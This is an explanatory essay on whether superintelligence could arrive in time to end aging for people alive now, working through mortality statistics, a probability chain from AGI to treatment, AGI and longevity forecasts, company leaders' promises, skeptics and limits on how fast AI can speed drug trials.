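# Could superintelligence extend our lives in time? Probabilities, expected values and their dependence on timelines

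## The question and the quantities it depends on

Most people alive today will die within the next several decades, mainly from diseases that become more common with age. Some philosophers and technologists think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field, could develop treatments that stop or reverse aging. If they are right, each year of delay in building it means the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived to receive the treatments. But superintelligence might also kill everyone, and rushing its development may make that more likely. Whether building it sooner would save lives on balance depends on when it arrives, how long treatments take after that, how many people die in the meantime, how great the risk of extinction is, and how quickly safety research reduces that risk.

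The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the case for speed bluntly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it.

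In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom also starts from his own mortality but reaches the opposite conclusion. He is 58, worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before reaching 65, and finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, a man of 58 has about an 8% chance of dying from ordinary causes before 65 at US death rates for 2023. A man of that age who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in those seven years well above 8% has reason to fear AI more than those causes.

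### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a forecast means little without its definition. Bostrom declines to give precise definitions of AGI and superintelligence, saying that his argument does not depend on where one ends and the other begins. *Launch* is the moment when developers put AGI or superintelligence into full use. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single such moment, but assuming a dated event makes the calculations manageable.

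The *mortality hazard* is the chance that a person alive at the start of a year dies during it. *Life expectancy* is the average number of years that people of a given age have left, and statisticians compute it from the hazards at all later ages. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) reports a life expectancy of 79.0 years at birth, 41.0 at age 40 and 19.7 at age 65. These "period" figures assume that people live their whole lives at the death rates of 2024, so they leave out any later medical progress, with or without AI.

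The hazard climbs steeply with age. Among US men the Social Security Administration puts it at 0.21% at age 30, 0.51% at 50, 2.3% at 70 and 16% at 90. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed the pattern in 1825, and his law still fits well from about 40 onwards:

hazard at a given age ≈ α × e^(β × age)

*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues, 2025) gives β ≈ 0.085 per year for US men in the 2010s, so the hazard of death doubles about every eight years (0.693 ÷ 0.085 ≈ 8.2). Demographers dispute how much this rise slows after age 80, because errors in the records can make death rates among the very old look lower than they are. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* examines this problem.

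The death rate rises exponentially with age, even though damage to molecules in the body builds up at a roughly steady pace. Flietner and colleagues explain this by modeling the body as a network whose nodes are health indicators such as blood pressure or cholesterol. Each node is either healthy or damaged. The more of its neighbors are damaged, the faster a healthy node fails and the more slowly a damaged one recovers, and death comes when two especially important nodes are damaged at once. Steady damage spread through such a network produces a death rate that rises exponentially over much of adult life. According to *Hacking Aging*, a 2018 paper on extending human life, no natural law requires this rise, and death risks can in principle stay flat for long periods or even fall with age. This does not rule out a treatment, but it is not evidence that one is near.

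Arias and colleagues put the hazard for an American aged 20 at 0.0714% a year. If it never changed, average remaining life would be 1 ÷ 0.000714, or about 1,400 years. It is actually 59.7 years because the hazard rises with age. The timing models use the 1,400-year figure to represent complete success against aging.

Medicine need not achieve that in one step. *Longevity escape velocity* is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so that a person's expected death stops getting closer. Under Gompertz's law, a man's hazard rises by about 9% with each year of age, and medicine would offset this by lowering the hazard at every age by a little over 8% a year. *Escape Velocity*, by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), put the required fall at about 10% a year, based on the ages at which most people die. De Grey complained that the economists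 whose essays he was reviewing had not discussed anything faster than 2%. The first treatments would only have to keep people alive until better ones came. He estimated that a 30% gain in healthy lifespan would give researchers about 20 more years to develop those for the first recipients.

People who are too frail when the first treatments arrive would gain a couple of decades at most, while people slightly younger would never become that frail. De Grey estimated that if death rates began falling by 10% a year and never stopped, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Medicine has never sustained such progress, so the estimate is more useful for showing how sharp the cut-off would be than for predicting when anyone will reach it.

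*Catastrophe risk* is the probability that launching the AI kills everyone alive. Many writers call this P(doom), though some also count outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, so their figures are not comparable with the ones used here.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A gamble with an 80% chance of 100 more years of life and a 20% chance of immediate death has an expected value of 80 years, although anyone who takes it gets either 100 years or none.

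On a *person-affecting view*, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. On an *impersonal view*, the good of possible future people counts too, which makes extinction far worse than the deaths of those now living. This is why Bostrom could argue in 2003 that even very long delays might be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The 2026 models use the person-affecting view. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that any judgment about which timeline is best all things considered would have to include other important factors.

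### The chain from AGI to a longer life

To benefit, a person has to get through several stages in order. A pseudonymous writer built a simulation around these stages in 2023, under the title *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Written as a formula, with the sum running over every year in which AGI might arrive, the chain is:

**chance of benefiting = sum over years of: P(AGI arrives that year) × P(alive then) × (1 − catastrophe risk) × P(treatments follow) × P(surviving the treatment lag)**

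The *treatment lag* is the time from AGI until treatments that stop or reverse aging reach patients. The probability that treatments follow at all is a separate factor, because aging might prove unsolvable even for very capable AI, or people might decide against solving it. If AGI may never come, the yearly probabilities in the first factor add up to less than one.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. A world in which AI improves very suddenly could have an early AGI, a short treatment lag and a high catastrophe risk. Combining one forecaster's early date with a second's short lag and a third's low risk may therefore describe a world that none of the three believes in. The chain also covers only life extension through AI, so it leaves out anyone who reaches longevity escape velocity through ordinary medicine.

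Suppose a man is 50 and AGI will arrive in either 10 or 30 years, with equal probability. The risk of catastrophe is 20% for the early date and 10% for the late one. If humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that treatments follow, and they take ten years to reach him. These inputs are invented for illustration. His chances of staying alive come from the Social Security Administration's life table, assuming death rates stay at their 2023 levels until the treatments arrive.

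| Factor | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives then | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| He is alive then | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No catastrophe | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Treatments follow | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| He survives the treatment lag | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.08 |

His chance of benefiting is the sum of the two products, about 33%. The other two-thirds consists of a 26% chance that he dies before AGI, a 12% chance that the AI kills him, a 12% chance that no treatment ever comes, and a 17% chance that he dies during the treatment lag. With these inputs, he is more likely to die waiting for the medicine than to be killed by the AI. Cutting the lag from ten years to five would raise his chance of benefiting to about 42%. Most of that gain comes from the late date, when he would be 80 and at high risk of dying.

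Under the same assumptions, a man of 20 has a 61% chance of benefiting if AGI comes in 10 years and 62% if it comes in 30, so a 20-year delay that halves the catastrophe risk barely changes his chances. For the man of 50, the same delay lowers the chance from 51% to 15%. The results differ only because the older man is more likely to die while waiting.

Of the five factors, individuals have the most obvious influence over their survival until AGI, and some already act on it. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, a 2025 essay on how technologists deal with mortality, describes the strategy of prolonging one's life to be alive for the next stage of science. It gives the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who takes many pills a day.

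### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The chain forecasts how likely a particular person is to live to benefit, and a high probability is not an argument for haste. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* argues in an appendix that bringing AGI forward saves some people from dying before it arrives, but also moves probability from surviving AGI to dying from it. It suggests that working on AI safety or simply living healthily seems a better choice, even for most purely selfish people. It also acknowledges that its model assumes later AGI is always safer, and calls this assumption shaky, since a delay might, for instance, give less careful developers time to catch up.

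Whether launching the AI raises average life expectancy is a separate question, which depends on the size of the gain as well as its probability. Suppose the only options are to launch now or never, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would double this to 80. Launching then raises the average if the catastrophe risk is below 50%, because at 50% the average is half of 80, or 40. The catastrophe risk at which launching and not launching have the same expected value is called the *break-even risk*. It rises with the length of life that success would bring, and for a gain of 1,400 years it is about 97%.

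However, an average can obscure large differences between age groups. If success gave everyone 80 more years of life, a 90-year-old man, who has about four years left, would gain in expectation at any catastrophe risk below 95%. A 20-year-old man, who has nearly 57 years left, would gain only if the risk were below 29%.

Launching now can be better than never launching but worse than launching in five years. Bostrom notes that the heart patient may be right to want the operation and still be right to wait for a more skillful surgeon. The best time to launch depends on how much another year of safety work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, compared with a person's risk of dying from ordinary causes during that year. Suppose a year's wait would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. A man of 50 has a 0.5% chance of dying in that year, so waiting raises his chance of being alive after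 the launch from 80% to just under 82%. A man of 80 has a 5.6% chance of dying in that year, so waiting lowers his chance from 80% to about 77%.

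## Forecasts of AGI and of an end to aging

For the 50-year-old man in the example above, it mattered a lot whether AGI came in 10 years or 30. Forecasts from 2026 differ by about that much. Some people expect AGI by 2030, while others think it probably won't arrive until the 2050s.

### When AGI might arrive

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a poll taken between April 20 and May 11. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The panelists estimated when more than half of them would agree that an AI system has met a demanding milestone. The system must be on the open market, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in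 each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition that AGI arrives this century. If we include the 20% chance that it does not, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by around 2057 and 60% by 2065. A model that uses 2050 as the median date therefore puts AGI roughly seven years earlier than these experts do. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

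Some results suggest that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. The panel also forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the best AI model could complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR, the organization that tests AI models on this measure, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Mathematics and programming are the fields in which AI has moved fastest, so these results are weaker evidence about when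 it will outperform professionals in every other office job.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026 its median forecast was November 2030 for the first "general" AI system and September 2027 for the first "weakly general" one. According to the Longterm Wiki, the general system must pass a Turing test (conversing so well that judges take it for a person), show robotic abilities and score highly on tests of knowledge and coding. The weakly general system has odder requirements, which according to The Decoder include solving the math portion of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a single system has to meet all of them. A question like this could stay open for years because nobody bothers to build such a system.

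These medians are unstable. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 that October, and it later returned to 2030. Metaculus' date for weakly general AI moved more than nine months earlier between June and July 2026. Some years ago, The Decoder reported that the forecast for weak AGI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. January 2026 has passed, and the question is still open.

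People who work on AI safety also expect AGI soon. In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled the attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The poll defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it. This group probably favors early dates, because people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of its dangers. Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to see a higher risk of extinction or permanent loss of control, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

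Progress in 2026 has shortened some forecasts. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil was less convinced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later. Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20% that AI would speed up its own development so much that it surpassed every human expert before 2029.

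| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 without that condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
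| AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | Able to do over 90% of jobs, physical ones included | 2033 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | Turing test, robotics, knowledge and coding tests | Nov 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Nov 2026 | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | A set of narrower tests in one system | Sept 2027 |

### How much definitions matter

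The two Metaculus questions give the cleanest comparison, since they ran on the same site at the same time. The harder definition moved the date by about three years. One of the safety leaders commented that they would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, and that they expected robots to be the limiting factor.

That is small compared with the 17 years between the safety leaders' 2033 and the expert panel's 2050. The panel's definition is stricter in that it requires top-level performance in every office occupation, but the safety leaders' definition includes physical work, which should make their date later. Most of the gap probably comes from which people the organizers asked.

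Definitions matter more for forecasts with nearer dates. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives dates for the "automated coder", a milestone well short of AGI. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026, the group's dates had become slightly earlier. A company could have an automated coder while its AI was still of little help in a biology laboratory, so a date for this milestone should not go into the chain as a date for AGI.

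Individual forecasters are also very unsure of their own dates. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if AGI comes this century, the middle half of the experts' distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. On the life table used earlier, the man of 50 has about a 98% chance of being alive in 2030 but only about 70% in 2050, so using a single date for AGI hides most of the uncertainty about whether he will live to see it.

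The milestone that matters for aging is AI good enough to develop the treatments, and none of the milestones above is quite that. If developing them takes superintelligence, there may be a further wait. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 researchers estimated how soon AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions once it could do most professions as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. The poll predates all of today's systems, and few people would now give such a long interval so much weight. Still, any such interval is part of the treatment lag, so the lag can be short only if the interval is too.

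### When aging might end

There are far fewer forecasts of an end to aging than of AGI, and most come from individuals. The best-known is from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reports that Kurzweil, now 78, expects longevity escape velocity around 2032. He thinks AI will let researchers screen millions of possible drugs and simulate biological processes that they now study through slow experiments. Even then, people would still die of accidents, violence and infections.

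According to doc.surf's *Longevity escape velocity*, Kurzweil said in 2018 that longevity escape velocity was 10 to 12 years away, which meant 2028 to 2030, and in 2024 he changed this to between 2029 and 2035. His central date has moved back about three years in the eight years since 2018. If he had kept saying "in 11 years", it would now be 2037. His forecast is better than one that recedes as fast as time passes, because it can be proved wrong, and the first of his dates, 2028, is only two years away.

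In a 2011 interview with Reuters, Aubrey de Grey, whose estimates of escape velocity appeared above, gave even odds of bringing aging under decisive medical control within about 25 years, or by 2036. Ten years later he kept the same odds and date, this time for reaching escape velocity. A forecast of even odds is hard to prove wrong, whatever happens by 2036. De Grey has also led charities that raise money for this research.

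Forecasters on Metaculus expect later dates. In October 2025, the median on *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) was May 2054. This is the date when life expectancy in some country starts to rise by at least one year per year and keeps doing so. Only 142 people had made a forecast, and a few weeks earlier, with 140 forecasters, the median was September 2050. A median that moves by almost four years in a few weeks is a weak basis for a calculation. It also looks inconsistent with the forecasts for a related question, which expect lifespans to start rising by more than 0.75 years per year in 2062, eight years after the faster rise. Differences in the resolution criteria may explain some of this.

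Other questions on the site point to the middle of the century or later:

- The median for Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019) of at least 100 years was 2060, with a 31% chance that it takes until after 2075.
- On Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults*, a question about adding 25 years or more to the average lifespan, the forecasters were close to evenly split, at 52%.
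- The median for Metaculus' *What will be the longest verified human lifespan on record* (2018) at the start of 2050 was 125 years, only about three more than the present record.

The last figure is less informative than it seems because the record would be slow to reflect a breakthrough. Even if aging stopped tomorrow, a person who is 90 today could not be older than 114 in 2050.

The site's forecasts for AGI and for aging can be reconciled, although their median dates are 21 years apart. In October 2025 the median was 2033 for general AI and 2054 for escape velocity, yet forecasters also gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available within five years of AGI. They gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by mid-2045, and 75% × 65% is 49%. If AGI means roughly the same thing in both questions, the chance of widely available treatments reaches about one half around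 2050, before counting any that take longer than five years. A forecaster can therefore expect treatments soon after AGI and still give a date in the 2050s, because AGI itself might come late. Subtracting one median from the other would greatly overstate the lag between AGI and treatments.

The 65% forecast is unstable. The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* stood at only 35% in January 2025, when 49 people had answered. Using 35% in the same multiplication gives 26%.

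### What the heads of AI companies promise

The boldest recent statements come from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made several in the weeks around the company's stock-market debut in November 2026. *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In another video he was much less definite, saying "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly". Together, the two remarks allow for dates from 2031 to 2041. After the debut, *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (Open Magazine, 2026) quoted him on AI compressing a century of medical progress into a decade, an idea he had set out in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He added that "all we have are early results" and that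 clinical trials would still take time.

Curing those diseases would not end aging. Even if cures lowered the death rate at every age by three-quarters, which is generous, the risk of death would still rise with age. That risk doubles about every eight years, so cutting it to a quarter is worth two doublings, or 16 years. An 80-year-old would face the risk that a 64-year-old faces now, and reaching escape velocity would take further cuts every year. Amodei has also predicted a doubling of human lifespans. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* points out that Americans would then live to about 160, decades longer than anyone has lived.

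Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made a much vaguer forecast for an even earlier date. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference in November 2026, he predicted "real significant strides" in biology and the curing of diseases over the next 12 to 18 months. He said only that it was possible that death would become a choice. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) says that people have been promising breakthroughs within 12 to 18 months ever since ChatGPT came out. Brockman's prediction would be hard to check in 2028 because almost any new drug could count as a stride.

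Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that the end of disease is within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". Topol (2026) collects this remark with similar ones by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

All of these people gain if investors and governments believe them. Altman has a second stake. Marcus's *Longevity Treatments for a 91-Year-Old?* reports that he personally put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company trying to rejuvenate aging cells. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has long promised radical life extension and, according to TechSpot, advises people to avoid dying "from something stupid" before 2030. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes him promising a gathering of longevity clinics that the wish for limitless life would begin to come true in the coming decade. A forecaster's interest doesn't make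 the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to pick the early end of an honest range, and early forecasts strengthen the case for haste.

### The skeptics

For the same reason, doubts count for more when they come from people who would profit from optimism. Alex Zhavoronkov runs Insilico, which uses AI to develop drugs, yet he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI will soon double lifespans is "absolute nonsense". According to *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026), his reason is that in 150 years of drug discovery, nobody has shown in clinical trials that any drug extends life. One of Insilico's own drugs, for a lung disease, appeared to make patients up to six years younger by some biological measures. Even so, Zhavoronkov expects to need another decade to prove that it works against aging, if regulators approve it at all.

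This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's date. If proof takes a decade even for a drug already in late trials, the first proof will not come before about 2036. A drug could lengthen lives before anyone had proved that it did, and much more capable AI might find faster ways to test one. But escape velocity by 2032 would need a series of such drugs, each in use within six years.

Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, says that AI will not cure cancer within a decade (Raphael Kahan, 2026, *Pharma giant's chief cools the enthusiasm*, ynet, in Hebrew). He argues that people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. The public-health researcher Stuart Jay Olshansky has asked people to stop promising lives of 100, 120 or 150 years, according to Gizmodo. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that language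 models learned from billions of examples of human writing, while no comparable store of data exists on the biochemistry of aging. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Amodei concedes that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises, calling this "by far the most accurate criticism" of them.

Most of these critics reject an early date without offering a later one. Their arguments are compatible with an end to aging in the 2050s, and even with the title of Andrew Steele's BBC Science Focus article, *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (2026). The article discusses the hope that people now in middle age might benefit. Someone who is 50 today will be 80 in 2056, so treatments would have to arrive within about three decades to help that person. The claim that they will is much weaker than Kurzweil's.

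### Do forecasters place the breakthrough within their own lifetimes?

Forecasters who hope to live to see a technology may be tempted to predict that it will arrive late in their own lifetime, just in time for them. This suspected bias is called the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It matters here because a longevity forecast from someone who wants to be saved could simply reflect that hope.

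In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, comparing each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the law held, the dates would have clustered shortly before the forecasters could expect to die, but they did not. Instead, more than a third of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years after they were made, and experts were no less likely than others to choose a date in that range.

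Müller and Bostrom likewise warn that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years from whenever they are made. The median in their poll was 2040, about 27 years ahead. The 2026 expert panel gave 2050, 24 years ahead, although its definition was harder to meet. The shorter forecasts on Metaculus and among safety leaders do not fit this pattern.

Surveys give some further evidence against the law, at least for AI. Müller and Bostrom reprint the votes from a 2006 conference for the field's 50th anniversary. Of the 123 people who answered, 100 thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. Most of the adults there therefore could not have expected to live to see it.

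The 2012 result rules out a strong tendency to choose dates just before one's death, but not a milder preference for dates within one's lifetime. A 40-year-old who says "in 20 years" will probably still be alive then, and the date alone doesn't show whether hope influenced the forecast. Wishful thinking may also be stronger in longevity forecasts, because people can be curious to see human-level AI, but they need a cure for aging to come before they die.

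The best-known longevity forecasters are too few for a proper test, and not all of them fit the pattern. Kurzweil fits it, since he will be 84 in 2032, and at current death rates an American man of 78 has roughly a 70% chance of living that long. De Grey, born in 1963, would be about 73 in 2036, which leaves a comfortable margin. Amodei is in his early forties, so the ten years in his forecast would end long before he reaches old age, and a commercial motive seems the more obvious concern in his case.

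A better test would ask people of different ages the same question at the same time. If hope drives the answers, older forecasters should give earlier dates than younger ones with the same expertise. The test would also have to include people who do not normally write about longevity, because those who expect aging to end long after their own deaths have little reason to publish a date.

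## From AGI to treatments for aging

Two forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree by decades about when aging will end, because they expect different lags between AGI and treatment. After AGI arrives, people or machines would still have to work out what causes aging, design a treatment, test it on animals and then on people, win approval for it, manufacture it and get it to billions of patients. AI could greatly speed up the thinking involved, but it would help less with the time spent waiting for cells to grow, patients to enroll and factories to be built.

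### Where the time goes

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei estimates that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months or more, and those on people years, or even decades if they measure long-term outcomes.

| Step | Thinking | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the causes of aging | Comparing theories, planning experiments | Growing cells, watching animals age |
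| Finding a treatment | Choosing a target, designing a drug or gene therapy | Making samples and trying them on cells |
| Animal tests | Planning, analysis | Months, or years if the animals must live out their lives |
| Human trials | Planning, analysis | Recruiting patients, then following them |
| Approval | Preparing and judging the evidence | Official procedures |
| Manufacture | Designing the process | Building and inspecting factories |
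| Access for billions | Planning delivery | Finding the money, training staff, reaching patients |

Insilico's drug rentosertib shows how unevenly AI has saved time so far. It targets idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico's AI identified a protein that promotes the scarring and then designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that the work from finding the protein to choosing a drug candidate took roughly 18 months. By publication, a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers was complete. But the first patient in the large phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, did not receive a dose until September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

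Phase 3 trials take years even when each patient is followed only briefly. A trial of another drug for the same disease runs from April 2026 to June 2029, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, but measures each patient's lungs over only 52 weeks. Most of the other 26 months goes to recruiting. If rentosertib's trial takes as long, it will end in late 2029, about five years after the discovery paper. Regulators will then still have to review the results. Even if an AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, it would have saved at most 18 months.

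The general rule is simple:

**total time = waiting time + thinking time ÷ speed-up**

Suppose a treatment takes 12 years to develop, with 8 spent waiting and 4 spent thinking. AI that thinks ten times as fast as people reduces the total to 8.4 years, and AI that thinks instantly reduces it to 8. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

| Waiting time | Thinking at today's speed | Ten times faster | Instantaneous |
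|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 12 years | 8.4 years | 8 years |
| 4 years | 8 years | 4.4 years | 4 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |

Halving the waiting time saves as much time as making all the thinking instantaneous. Once the thinking is ten times faster, even faster AI can save at most another five months, while every year cut from the trials brings the treatment a year closer. If researchers need three attempts because the first two fail, and each attempt depends on what they learned from the one before, the waiting alone takes 24 years.

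### Amodei's argument for a compressed century

Amodei thinks the waiting time can shrink too. He counts from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which is more demanding than AGI as defined here. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory work. He predicts it would achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100.

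His main argument is that with many more talented researchers, biology could produce major discoveries at least ten times as often. He estimates that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. These discoveries are often new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

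Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that seemed just as promising and led nowhere. But the forecast could hold even if only part of biology sped up. If major discoveries account for half of progress, and AI multiplied them by ten while the other half continued at its present pace, biology would still move 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, which is at the low end of Amodei's range.

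He doubts that a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year. More researchers working in parallel can explore more possibilities without making the first round of experiments finish sooner.

Amodei concedes that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but he attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. Weak effects are hard to distinguish from chance, and the number of patients needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so a drug with a fifth of the effect needs about 25 times as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects really effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish, with a few tries.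 In the example above, three attempts in a row would then take three years of waiting instead of 24.

The vaccines could be tested quickly, though, because millions of people were catching the virus. A trial could show within months that vaccinated people caught it less often. Aging takes decades to kill people, so showing that a treatment delays death could take much longer.

### Why past gains do not lead to 150

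Amodei gives a looser argument for his forecast of a doubled lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so he calls it "on trend" for a compressed 21st century to double it again, to 150. In a footnote he grants that slowing aging is biologically different from curing diseases, but he expects science to find some way to continue the trend. He also notes that some drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks that once people live to 150, they may be able to reach escape velocity, though biology might not allow it.

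The trouble with the trend is that it came mostly from fewer people dying young. A child saved from an infection may live another 70 years, while someone saved from cancer at 85 may gain only a few. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest life. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) reports that average life expectancy has risen in recent decades but maximum lifespan has not.

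Even average life expectancy is now rising more slowly. Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-living populations rose by an average of six and a half years over the period. That is less than a quarter of a year per calendar year, while escape velocity requires at least one year per calendar year.

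The study also estimated that, without a breakthrough, an average of 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in 2019 across the ten populations will live to 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, 12.8% and 4.4%, and the United States had 3.1% and 1.3%. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* explains why each further year is hard to gain. Raising male life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in death rates from all causes, which is close to the 8% that Gompertz's law implies. Raising female life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut.

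*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, January 2026) is a partial answer to Olshansky. It covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. Across all regions, men gained an average of 101 days of life expectancy per year in the 1990s but only 65 in the 2010s. In the tenth of regions where men lived longest, the gain fell only from 90 days to 77. Much of the slowdown therefore came from regions that were falling behind, in large part because of deaths between the ages of 55 and 74.

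This is good news for ordinary medicine, but it does not support the doubling of life expectancy. Over the whole period, the record life expectancy among these regions rose by 82 days a year for men and 49 for women. A hundred years at that pace would add about 22 years for men and 13 for women. If AI compressed that century of gains into a decade, life expectancy would be around 100, not 150.

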